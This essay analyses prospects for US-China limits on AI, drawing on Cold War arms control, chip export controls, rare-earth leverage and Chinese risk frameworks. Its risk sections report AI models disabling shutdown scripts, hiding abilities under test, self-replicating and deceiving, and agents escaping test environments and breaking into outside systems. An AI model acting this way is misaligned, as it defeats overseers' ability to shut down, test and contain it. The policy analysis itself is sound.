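The difficulty of checking a limit on AI would largely depend on what the limit counted. Satellites could help check a cap on the number of large data centres. A cap on chips would probably need inspectors, but they could count hardware without seeing the models that ran on it, much as the sensor at the Soviet missile plant left permitted designs secret.

A cap on the size of training runs would be harder to verify. The same chips can train a model one month and run one for customers the next, so inspectors would need records of how the chips had been used, which could reveal a company's methods. A ban on models above a certain level of ability would be harder still. Inspectors would have to test the models themselves, including undeclared ones, and a company can copy a model's weights like any other file.

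The limits that are easiest to check may also reduce danger the least. If two governments capped only the number of large data centres, companies could fill those sites with better chips and find better ways of using those chips. In the inequality, E and C would fall, but so would Δp.

Inspectors would have less time to detect a new data centre than they had to detect a new battleship. Finke, using figures from Epoch AI, reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site would take twelve. If rivals are only months apart, a site that went unnoticed for a year could change which of them was ahead.

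Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky for a state when private firms own the sites and the press already reports freely on the country, and more risky when the state is secretive and the army runs the sites. China falls in between, because companies train its leading models but the government controls the press and keeps much about the economy and the army secret. Its record of admitting chemical weapons inspectors is a limited guide to how it would view AI inspections, because armies use chemical weapons for only a few purposes. If AI spreads through an army, an inspector who studies one system may learn about many others.

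Vaynman and Volpe suggest that where limits on capabilities are impractical, states could limit behaviour instead. China's nuclear no-first-use pledge is a limit of this kind. Two governments could agree not to use AI to attack each other's hospitals, and they would need to watch only for attacks, not inspect the models behind them. But a victim could respond only after the damage was done, and tracing an attack to a government can be hard.

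### The Soviet Union before and after it caught up

The Soviet Union is the best historical test, because it negotiated with the United States both from far behind and from near equality. Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946, when it had no atomic bomb and the plan would have kept it from building one. G in the inequality would have been very large.

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing missiles, bombers and missile defences at their current levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused. According to Coe and Vaynman's appendix, it objected to the inspections, and the freeze would also have left it with fewer weapons than the United States. American officials privately doubted that they could accept the inspections either. The inequality predicts this refusal, but there were at least two reasons for it, each sufficient on its own, so the case cannot show which mattered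 more.

Moscow was also slow to accept limits on missile defence. When Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to give up a race in missile defences in 1967, Kosygin replied angrily that "defense is moral, aggression is immoral", according to ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*.

The two governments began strategic arms talks in November 1969. In 1972 they signed an interim agreement, known as SALT I, that allowed the Soviet Union 2,347 long-range missiles on land and at sea and the United States 1,710. By then, Wu writes, the Soviet Union had more offensive missiles than the United States and was adding about 200 a year, while Washington had no plans to add any. A separate treaty limited missile defences, where Moscow feared American technology. The Soviet Union was therefore ahead in missile numbers but behind in some of the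 most important technology, including missiles that carried several independently aimed warheads. The interim agreement did not restrict putting multiple warheads on a missile.

The terms each side preferred also changed with its position, and the United States too wanted a common ceiling when it trailed on the measure under discussion. Because the 1972 agreement left the United States with fewer missiles, Senator Henry Jackson persuaded the Senate to demand equality in future agreements. In 1974 the two leaders agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missiles and bombers, a ceiling that the Soviet Union's missile allowance alone nearly reached. In 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed that each side halve its strategic weapons. The Americans noticed that the Soviet Union, which had more warheads, would still have more afterwards, and the eventual treaty limited each side to 6,000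 warheads.

Equal limits could still favor one side. Paul Nitze, a former American negotiator, objected that the 1974 ceiling ignored how much weight each missile could carry. He estimated that the Soviet Union would have ended up with twice the total American capacity. A common ceiling on training compute would cause a similar dispute, because it would not limit how efficiently Chinese companies use that compute.

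### Parity, the missile crisis, cost or vulnerability

Parity is the most common explanation for the change in Moscow, but between 1964 and 1972 it arrived at about the same time as an easier way to check compliance, so SALT I alone is not enough to separate their effects. The timing fits the parity explanation, since serious talks on missile numbers came only as the Soviet Union caught up. Coe and Vaynman stress that American satellites had also become good enough to count missile silos and submarines without inspectors, and the negotiators shifted from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, which the satellites could see. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the missiles' new appearance.

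The Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963 while it was still behind in missiles, so a trailing power does not refuse every limit, even though China refused this one. Negotiators had disagreed over how many inspections a ban on underground tests would require, and the treaty avoided that dispute by leaving those tests out. In the failed talks on anti-satellite weapons, two roughly equal powers could not agree on a limit that neither knew how to verify, so parity does not guarantee agreement.

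The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 may have encouraged arms control by making the danger of nuclear war feel real. AFSA's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, a short history from the association of American diplomats, calls it the first impetus to true nuclear arms control. President John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that it would have led to nuclear war at one in three or more. Finke argues that a strong belief in nuclear danger later led states to accept international inspections they might otherwise have found too costly or intrusive. The crisis explains the agreements of 1963 better than the cap on missiles, which came nine years later.

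Cost is a weaker explanation, at least for the timing. The CIA estimated in 1978 that military spending took 11 to 13 per cent of Soviet national output, and outside estimates show it rising from the 1950s to the 1970s, both before and after SALT I. Cost did make the 1972 bargain easier for Washington to accept, because Congress had no plans to fund a large missile defence system anyway.

The remaining explanation is that each side accepted its own vulnerability. If neither could prevent devastating retaliation, building more missiles or a large missile defence would add little safety. Kosygin rejected that idea in 1967, but by 1972 his government had signed a treaty that barred both countries from defending their whole territory against missiles. Moscow may have changed its view of nuclear war or wanted to stop a race in missile defences that it expected to lose.

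Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, doubts that the search for strategic stability, a balance in which neither side gains by striking first, explains the talks. He argues that the superpowers used arms control to prevent war by containing challenges to their joint dominance. If so, the closest parallel in AI would be an agreement to keep others from getting dangerous models, which would fit poorly with Chinese companies' habit of publishing their models. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds several motives behind the 1972 treaty on missile defence, including the pursuit of advantage.

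The evidence best supports the view that a trailing power gains from a limit when the two sides are roughly equal, there is a workable way to check compliance, and each side gives up something the other fears. In 1972 Moscow accepted a limit on its missile force, whose growth Washington wanted to stop, and Washington accepted one on missile defences. China is well behind in AI compute, so it has less to offer than the Soviet Union did in return for an American concession. The concession Beijing would most like is access to advanced chips.

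## What chip export controls do to China's willingness

US export controls already limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get, and China never agreed to them. If the United States proposed a ceiling on compute, China would consider whether a deal would loosen the controls and whether the United States would tighten them anyway.

### From buying chips to renting them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, introduced the controls in October 2022. They required American companies to get a licence to sell China chips above a set level of performance, or equipment for making advanced chips. A year later BIS extended the controls to more products and countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. It also blacklisted two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries,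 so factories needed a licence before sending them any chips. Since November 2023 the licence requirement has also applied to Chinese companies abroad. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance that the requirement covers a subsidiary anywhere if its parent company is headquartered in China.

Washington has also loosened the controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and new controls on some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

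In January 2026 the United States allowed some sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which had presumed that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, began to judge applications case by case, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The terms included a 25 per cent tariff and a cap on sales at half the volume American customers buy. The rule, published in the Federal Register, also requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment and the applicant to list any remote users in China and seven other places.

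The rule of 19 November 2026 concerns chips that Chinese companies rent. A company that cannot import a chip can still use it over the internet in a foreign data centre. The New York Times reported that the firm Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor. The House of Representatives had already voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap. BIS (2026) said the new rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

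Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. BIS sets the threshold at 12 million on its measure of processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them, far fewer than the many thousands used to train a frontier model. Operators must count linked data centres together, so they cannot avoid the threshold by splitting work between sites. Operators already above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that exporters now also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American buyers.

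A week later, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cited people familiar with Moonshot's plans, who said the company expects the usual six months between its major releases to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Moonshot's rival Z.AI had already missed its November date for a new flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, and the new rule could delay the model into 2027. The sources are anonymous, and Moonshot's estimate is for the worst case. BIS may grant some licences.

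By a rough calculation, releasing models every twelve months instead of every six could raise Moonshot's average lag behind the American frontier from five months to eight. Its best model was about two months behind when the company published its weights. If the lag then grows by a day every day until the next release, it goes from two months to eight over a six-month cycle, and from two to fourteen over a twelve-month cycle. China's overall lag might grow by less than this, because other Chinese companies release models in between, or by more, because a company with less compute would probably be further behind on the day of release.

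### Two opposite effects

The controls can make Beijing less willing to accept a negotiated limit, because they support its belief that such limits exist to hold China back. The day after the Commerce Department issued the November rule, a Foreign Ministry spokesman called it "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Beijing has an interest in saying so, but Morrison Foerster also describes the controls as intended to limit Chinese companies' access to the compute they need for frontier models. Beijing saw the 1963 test ban as a similar attempt to stop its progress, but it could stay out of that treaty and cannot opt out of the controls.

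The controls also encourage China to make its own chips. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a prize essay by Charlie Andrade, an American student, argues that they strengthened Chinese officials' conviction that China must not rely on any other power in a sector critical to its security. Self-sufficiency in advanced manufacturing had been a national goal since 2020, so the controls reinforced an existing policy. The controls also protect Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei from Nvidia, their strongest competitor, so some Chinese companies would probably lose from a deal that brought Nvidia back. And if China could make enough good chips, Washington would have much less to offer in return for limits on AI.

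The chip shortage also gives Chinese companies a reason to build more efficient models. In late November Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters and said a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. If such gains continue, a cap on training compute will hold Chinese companies back less than it would have a year ago.

But the controls also give Beijing a reason to negotiate, because Washington can offer chips that Beijing wants. The invented numbers in the earlier table show how this could work. China refused a freeze because its losses of 10 exceeded the benefit of 8, so relief from the controls worth more than 2 to China would change its answer. A freeze that preserved Washington's lead would bring it the same benefit of 8 with losses of only 2, so it could give up anything less than 6 and still gain. Chips worth between 2 and 6 would therefore leave both governments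 better off.

The result depends on China actually observing the freeze. If China later abandoned the agreement, it would keep the chips, and the United States would have lost part of its lead. Extra chips would also make a freeze harder to maintain, because Chinese companies could use them to train better models unless inspectors could see how the chips were being used.

### Pressure, relief or separate talks

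Beijing has consistently wanted to negotiate over the controls in its talks with Washington. It raised them in Geneva in 2024, and the American side excluded them in September 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Washington has not said what China could do about its own AI to get the controls lifted, so China has less incentive to negotiate than the calculation suggests.

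McGuire wants to keep chips out of the talks and tighten the controls. He says China still gets around them by buying American chips, renting them, smuggling them through other countries and using American equipment to make its own. The November rule deals mainly with renting, while the January policy made buying easier. He expects a wider American lead to make China more willing to accept limits and more afraid to cheat, because better American models would help Washington detect and punish violations.

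The controls have been in place since 2022, and on Epoch AI's figures the lag of Chinese models has shrunk since then. McGuire can reply that the controls had loopholes, and that China would be closer still without them. A bigger difficulty for his argument is that with a lead of eighteen months or two years, Washington could do without an agreement, and Beijing might doubt that it would keep one. He accepts that his plan needs the United States to offer "even modest constraints" on its own models just when China has least to give in return.

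Singer rejects "chips for safety", a trade in which the United States would ease its chip controls in return for Chinese commitments to stronger safety measures. He thinks the 2024 talks failed partly because the Chinese side came to get the controls lifted. In his view, the most extreme risks now worry both countries, so each has its own reason to manage them and Washington does not need to offer concessions. This argument is strongest for measures that require little of China, such as comparing methods of testing models, and weaker for a cap on compute, which would reduce China's chance of catching up.

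China replies that Washington cannot separate chip controls from talks on AI limits. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes the Commerce Ministry's complaint that the November rule departs from the consensus between Trump and Xi. The rule also conflicts with one of Cai Cuihong's conditions for cooperation, that governments should not use AI security to justify restrictions on cloud services. McGuire and Singer could answer that China kept talking anyway.

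Those who would loosen the controls can argue that Beijing will not trust an offer of restraint from a government that is cutting off its chips. McGuire objects that loosening them gambles American security on China's goodwill. The January sales did not test either claim, because Washington attached a tariff and conditions on the buyers but asked for no limit on Chinese AI in return. Ten months later it tightened the controls again, although China had by then agreed to the AI incident channel. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that American chip policy depends little on how China behaves in AI talks.

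### China's counter-leverage

China can restrict supplies too. It mines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and refines more than 90 per cent of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025 exporters have needed a licence for seven of these metals, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into powerful magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

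The two governments escalated in the autumn of 2025. On 30 September BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they own by half or more (Foley Hoag, *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications*). In October China brought more rare earths under control and claimed authority over some foreign products made with Chinese material, much as Washington has long done with chips. Trump and Xi then met in South Korea, and each side suspended its new measures for a year. The American suspension runs from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). By restricting minerals, China won some relief from American technology controls without promising anything about AI.

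China's suspension of new rare earth controls was due to lapse on 10 November 2026. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that the Commerce Ministry extended it the day before by two months, to 10 January 2027. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that Washington formalised the longer truce the same day. The licences China introduced in April 2025 stayed in force.

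The chip rule came a week later. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. It could soon have retaliated easily by letting its pause on restricting exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States end on 27 November. Instead, it extended that pause too, to 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

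Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, offered one explanation in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). She said officials in Beijing blame the latest curbs on divisions within the Trump administration and want to preserve their relationship with the president. China, she said, "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls". But Beijing may be holding back its strongest threat until January. The two extensions put both mineral deadlines before mid-February, when overseas data centres must have licences to keep serving large Chinese customers.

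China's control of rare earths weakens both the pressure on Beijing and its incentive to accept a limit on AI. McGuire's campaign would have to continue even if China retaliated by restricting supplies to American industry and weapons makers. And if Beijing can get chips in exchange for minerals, it has little reason to offer a cap on its models.

### Dependence in the nuclear record

The United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other, but neither relied on the other for its weapons. McGuire points out that they never helped each other's nuclear programmes, and thinks the same should apply to AI. Today the United States and China each supply materials or components that the other's military and technology industries need. A government can cut off supplies without starting a war, so the threat is easier to use than a nuclear one and less likely to frighten both sides into an agreement.

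The closest parallel to chip controls between the Cold War superpowers is probably the American grain embargo. The Soviet Union bought large amounts of American grain in the 1970s. President Jimmy Carter restricted the sales in 1980 after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Moscow turned to Argentina and other sellers, and Ronald Reagan lifted the embargo the next year. Andrade, drawing on the political scientist William Norris, argues that economic pressure works only if the target cannot buy the same thing elsewhere. Nvidia's best chips and refined rare earths are much harder to replace than grain was.

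China's nuclear history offers a closer parallel to the chip controls. In 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to help China build a bomb and to give it a sample weapon. It broke the promise in June 1959, citing its test-ban talks with the West, and withdrew its experts in 1960. China carried on alone, gave its first bomb the code name 596 after the year and month of the refusal, and tested it in 1964. The cut-off delayed the programme but did not make Beijing more willing to accept limits. Chips may be harder to replace than Soviet help was, because China needed to master a bomb design only once, while its chipmakers have to catch up with an industry that keeps improving.

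### What would show which effect is stronger

The events of 2026 do not separate the two effects, because China accepted risk-reduction measures both after Washington had loosened the controls and after it had tightened them. In July, accusations that Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia hardware put cooperation on AI at risk (Yu, 2026, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*), but the two governments agreed on a dialogue two months later. In the week of the November rule, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), but they left the dispute over chips unresolved. The controls have evidently not stopped China from accepting agreements that require it to give up little, but nobody has yet seen how they affect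 its response to one that would require it to give up a lot.

A Chinese offer to take on a specific obligation would be the best evidence that the controls make Beijing more willing to bargain. For example, China might offer to count the chips in its largest data centres in return for licences to rent chips abroad. A request for chips in exchange for general promises about safety would show only that China wants chips, which is already clear.

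If resentment is stronger, Beijing will probably walk away from AI talks when Washington tightens the controls, as it dropped nuclear consultations because of US arms sales to Taiwan. It might also steer Chinese companies toward Huawei's chips even when Washington would license better ones. That would suggest that Beijing values independence from American chips more than access to them, and that easing the controls would do little to make it accept limits on AI.

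McGuire's prediction will take longer to test. It implies that if the new rule holds and China's lag grows well beyond a year, Beijing will begin to ask for limits on American models and accept some checks on its own. If Beijing responds only by spending more on chip factories, the nuclear record will have been the better guide. In January, the two countries may reach a deal that fits neither account, in which China extends its mineral suspensions again, Washington grants some of the data-centre licences, and AI limits play no part.

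## Whether Beijing sees AI as a danger that agreement could reduce

Washington could offer chips to make a limit more attractive, but a government may also accept a limit because it fears what will happen without one. American arms control theory assumes that rivals share a fear of accidental war, however much they distrust each other. By Wu's account, as long as Chinese nuclear planners doubted that their forces would survive a first strike, they did not see avoiding unnecessary risk as an interest they shared with the United States.

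China's leaders might reason differently about AI if they fear the technology itself as well as the country that leads in it. But fear alone would not be enough for them to accept a limit, because the benefit of a limit in the earlier inequality depends on how much danger it removes. A government that thinks its own regulators can deal with a danger has little reason to sign a treaty about it.

### Official warnings

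Every September since 2024, a Chinese standards committee called TC260 has published a framework that lists the risks of AI and ways to reduce them. The committee works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In 2024 it said it could not rule out that future AI would copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humans for control (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). In 2025 it added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence. It also warned that terrorists could use AI to design and make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons (Jiang, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, 2025).

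TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that have already disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, hidden their abilities when they detected a test, and broken out of test environments into real outside systems. The committee also sees signs that AI is starting to improve itself, and warns that progress may outrun human control. It wants work on common rules for catastrophic risks. But it also calls innovation the first priority, and lists export controls that cut off supplies of chips and software among security risks.

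These frameworks are not binding. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) concluded that TC260 wrote the 2025 version mainly for a domestic audience. The regulator released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, not at the United Nations meetings a week later, and the 2024 version had quickly led to work on Chinese technical standards. The official English translation does suggest a diplomatic purpose, but the paper found that the framework laid no groundwork for any specific international agreement. The domestic focus makes the framework better evidence of real concern, but weaker evidence of interest in a treaty.

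Chinese regulators have started turning the warnings into rules. In May 2026 they issued guidelines for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers must improve their ability to detect and block improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In July Xi said AI should "always remain under human control".

But Xi also describes AI as a major source of growth. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he compared it with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government plans to spread AI throughout the economy, partly because it hopes this will help with falling prices and an ageing population. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice. The wording of the 2026 framework suggests this has not changed much.

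### Testing for extreme risks

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models for the dangers that TC260 describes. For each danger, its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) considered where someone might use a model, who might cause harm with it and which abilities they would need. It set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for unacceptable outcomes. No model crossed a red line, but some reasoning models crossed the yellow lines for self-replication and deception. The 2026 update added harder cyberattack scenarios and examined how agents can go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. According to Singer, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said that the laboratory's results resembled his own company's.

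Other Chinese researchers are doing similar work. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tests for frontier risks, developed under the lead of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

Some leading companies publish much less. An unofficial review, *DeepSeek V4*, found that the technical report on DeepSeek's flagship model did not discuss safety. DeepSeek's model card explains how the company keeps credit card and identification numbers out of its training data, which protects privacy but does not prevent cyberattacks. DeepSeek may run safety tests without publishing them, but the omission suggests that neither regulators nor customers press it very hard to report on extreme risks.

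Z.AI went further in November 2026, when it published a risk framework for open-weight models with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) advises developers of these models to act on warning signs earlier than developers of closed models would, because they cannot monitor or recall a model after publishing its weights. The framework leaves loss of control out of its list of risks, on the ground that no substantial evidence shows that publishing weights makes it worse, but it adopts red lines from an earlier framework that covers this risk.

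### Misuse by criminals and terrorists

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company withheld it from the general public. Few Chinese observers loudly doubted Anthropic's claims about the model, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*. One anonymous security researcher expected Mythos to matter mainly because it would let people with no training attempt attacks that had once taken experts months.

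Both governments would suffer from such attacks. According to AI Safety in China, Bessent said in May that the coming talks would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors. But a strict agreement of that kind would constrain China more than the United States, because leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights and most leading American ones do not. In 2025 TC260 acknowledged that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but the only remedy it proposed was better assessment of flaws that spread from one model to others. Tse and colleagues argue that only well-resourced attackers can run and modify the largest open models, which gives Beijing a reason not to restrict them yet. China can therefore gain from exchanging warnings and testing methods, but has less reason to accept a rule against publishing weights.

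Beijing also worries about political misuse of AI, which Washington would not help it prevent. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six risks from AI. The first was a threat to political security, because "hostile forces" could use AI to spread rumours cheaply (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Sheehan and Singer found that control of political content had been the main motive for China's binding AI rules. Beijing can censor such content at home, but it is hard to imagine an American government agreeing to suppress speech that the Communist Party considers hostile.

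### Loss of control

A runaway AI system could do harm in any country, but the Party has an additional reason for concern because the system would be outside the Party's control.

This danger became less hypothetical in the summer of 2026. In July AI agents from OpenAI escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face used a Chinese model, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack. In August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. Chinese regulators can order Moonshot to improve its safeguards, but they have no authority over OpenAI. An agreement could therefore protect China from some accidents that its own rules cannot prevent. It might also appeal to Beijing because the strongest models, which are probably the hardest to control, are American, so a shared limit would restrain them first.

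The Americans brought technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks to discuss AI's most extreme risks, but Singer says the Chinese side was interested mainly in chip controls. Beijing apparently still saw runaway AI as a theoretical question. Singer thinks both sides are now concerned about it.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that the leading companies must slow the improvement of their models. China's Foreign Ministry called his warning fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War' tactic* (2026). TC260 published its own warning about self-improving AI on the same day as the Foreign Ministry's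 remarks.

This is less inconsistent than it looks, because Amodei's proposal had combined a slowdown with tighter controls on China. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. Chinese officials had good reason to reject that package even if they thought a slowdown sensible, so we cannot tell from their response how they would treat a slowdown without new controls. Four days after its editorial, Global Times accepted in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) that there were legitimate safety concerns for the world to discuss, but accused the American executives of protecting their market dominance.

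### A decisive American lead

Chinese officials also fear what the United States could do with AI under its control. They privately see Mythos as a possible offensive weapon and resent Anthropic's refusal to let China use it, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. In his article, Chen named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, though he did not say anyone had used them against China.

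Being shut out leaves China exposed. Anthropic gave companies including Microsoft and Google early access to Mythos so they could find and repair software flaws. ChinaTalk quotes analysts at the consulting firm IDC in China, who note that Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies use much of the same software but must find the flaws themselves. The analysts expect the gap in security technology to widen.

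This fear resembles the worry about a first strike in Wu's account of nuclear policy, and so far it has mostly encouraged China to compete. A Chinese cybersecurity firm soon claimed that its AI could find flaws on nearly the same scale as Mythos, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen called for more research into chips and software, a platform to monitor AI risks and faster legislation. He also wanted fair and open international rules, but the article mentions no proposal to cap what either country could build.

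A much greater fear could lead China to seek limits. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney examines the theory that great powers would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. He estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone succeeded. If China did expect that, he thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that it would use sabotage to delay the American effort by six months or more. He also thinks a China frightened enough to attack data centres would probably restrain its own AI if the Americans slowed down. These are one researcher's guesses about a situation nobody has faced, but they show why the same fear can produce either a race or a bargain. China will prefer to race while it believes it can keep up, and Delaney notes that it may trust its ability to follow quickly.

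Much depends on whether Chinese leaders expect superintelligence. Delaney writes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to it. Leaders with those doubts would worry less about both runaway AI and an overwhelming American lead, and might well see American warnings as marketing or an attempt at containment. The same doubts could make a limit on the largest training runs seem a smaller sacrifice, since China would not expect to give up a decisive weapon, though it would still give up economic growth that Beijing wants.

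Chinese leaders' doubts that scaling will lead to superintelligence could fade quickly. TC260 already treats self-improving AI as a trend that needs watching. Delaney warns that if scaling does lead to superintelligence while Chinese leaders still doubt it, China may be caught by surprise. In that case, it would have had little reason to ask for a limit in time.

### How far experts speak for the leadership

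Published opinion in China shows more concern about AI than Chinese policy does. AI Safety in China reports that in February 2026 Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, called at the Munich Security Conference for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. In May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. It argued that only China and the United States could lead the world toward an effective framework.

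These are not fringe views, and scholars could hardly repeat them so often if the leadership objected. But letting scholars discuss a danger is much weaker evidence of concern than making sacrifices to reduce it. Official warnings can also have institutional motives. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the internet regulator maintains its influence through the annual updates of the frameworks, so their growing lists of risks may partly reflect its wish to stay important.

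Ideas have probably moved in both directions between China's leadership and the experts who advise the regulator. TC260 wrote about machines competing with humans for control nearly two years before Xi's July speech, so the concern did not begin with him. Xi's speech posed four questions for the age of AI, including "How to get along with thinking machines?", and two months later TC260 presented its 2026 framework as part of the search for answers. The experts evidently influence the leadership's wording or follow it closely. It is much less certain that they have changed its priorities, because the rules so far call for Chinese companies to control their models better, not to build less capable ones.

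## What China's AI governance proposals would require of China

China has promoted AI rules abroad as well as at home. Since October 2023 it has published a set of global principles, sponsored a UN resolution, drawn up an action plan and founded an international organisation in Shanghai. Dodge and Hochberg would expect these texts to contain nothing that would slow a Chinese company, whereas Cai's principle of reciprocity implies that China would have duties too.

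China's proposals include duties for China itself, but most of these would not restrain it, because either no act would clearly break them or nobody could tell if China broke them.

| Text | Main duties for China | Main duties for others | Measurable? | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Keep AI under human control, test it by level of risk | The same, and no "unilateral coercive measures" | Only the duty aimed at export controls | Nobody |
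| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Cooperate on the risks of frontier models | The same | No | Nobody |
| General Assembly resolution, July 2024 | Help developing countries build AI capacity | The same, and do not discriminate in business | No | Nobody |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Assess risks, share information about threats | The same | No | Nobody |
| White paper, November 2025 | Keep weapons under human control, stay out of AI arms races | Remove barriers to technology | No | Nobody |
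| Treaty founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Pay yearly contributions | The same, for members | Contributions only | The organisation's council |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Provide training, cooperation centres and weather warnings | Stop overstretching national security | The aid, yes | Countries that receive it |

### The principles of 2023 to 2025

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Within days, China's ambassador to the UN sent the text to the secretary-general (*Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). The official English version, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), calls on developers to keep AI under human control and to build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. It also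 calls for a testing system based on levels of risk.

Chinese companies would have to follow these principles like everyone else. But China leaves each government to decide what counts as control and how strict the tests should be, and asks for "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". Beijing already regulates its own AI companies, so it could say it was already complying when it published the text.

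China opposes countries forming exclusive groups to obstruct others' AI development or disrupting the supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures". This demand falls on the United States, and it would be the easiest for outsiders to check, because anyone can see whether Washington has lifted its chip export controls.

Some of the principles could still embarrass Beijing. China says it opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs, and a well-documented Chinese influence campaign that used AI would contradict that position. It also says all countries should have equal rights to develop AI. A freeze that preserved the American lead would conflict with this principle, but the same limit for every country would fit it fairly well.

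Two weeks after Xi's announcement, China joined the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The signatories went further than China's own initiative by accepting that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study these risks together and develop policies in response, but allowed that national approaches might differ. The declaration has no legal force.

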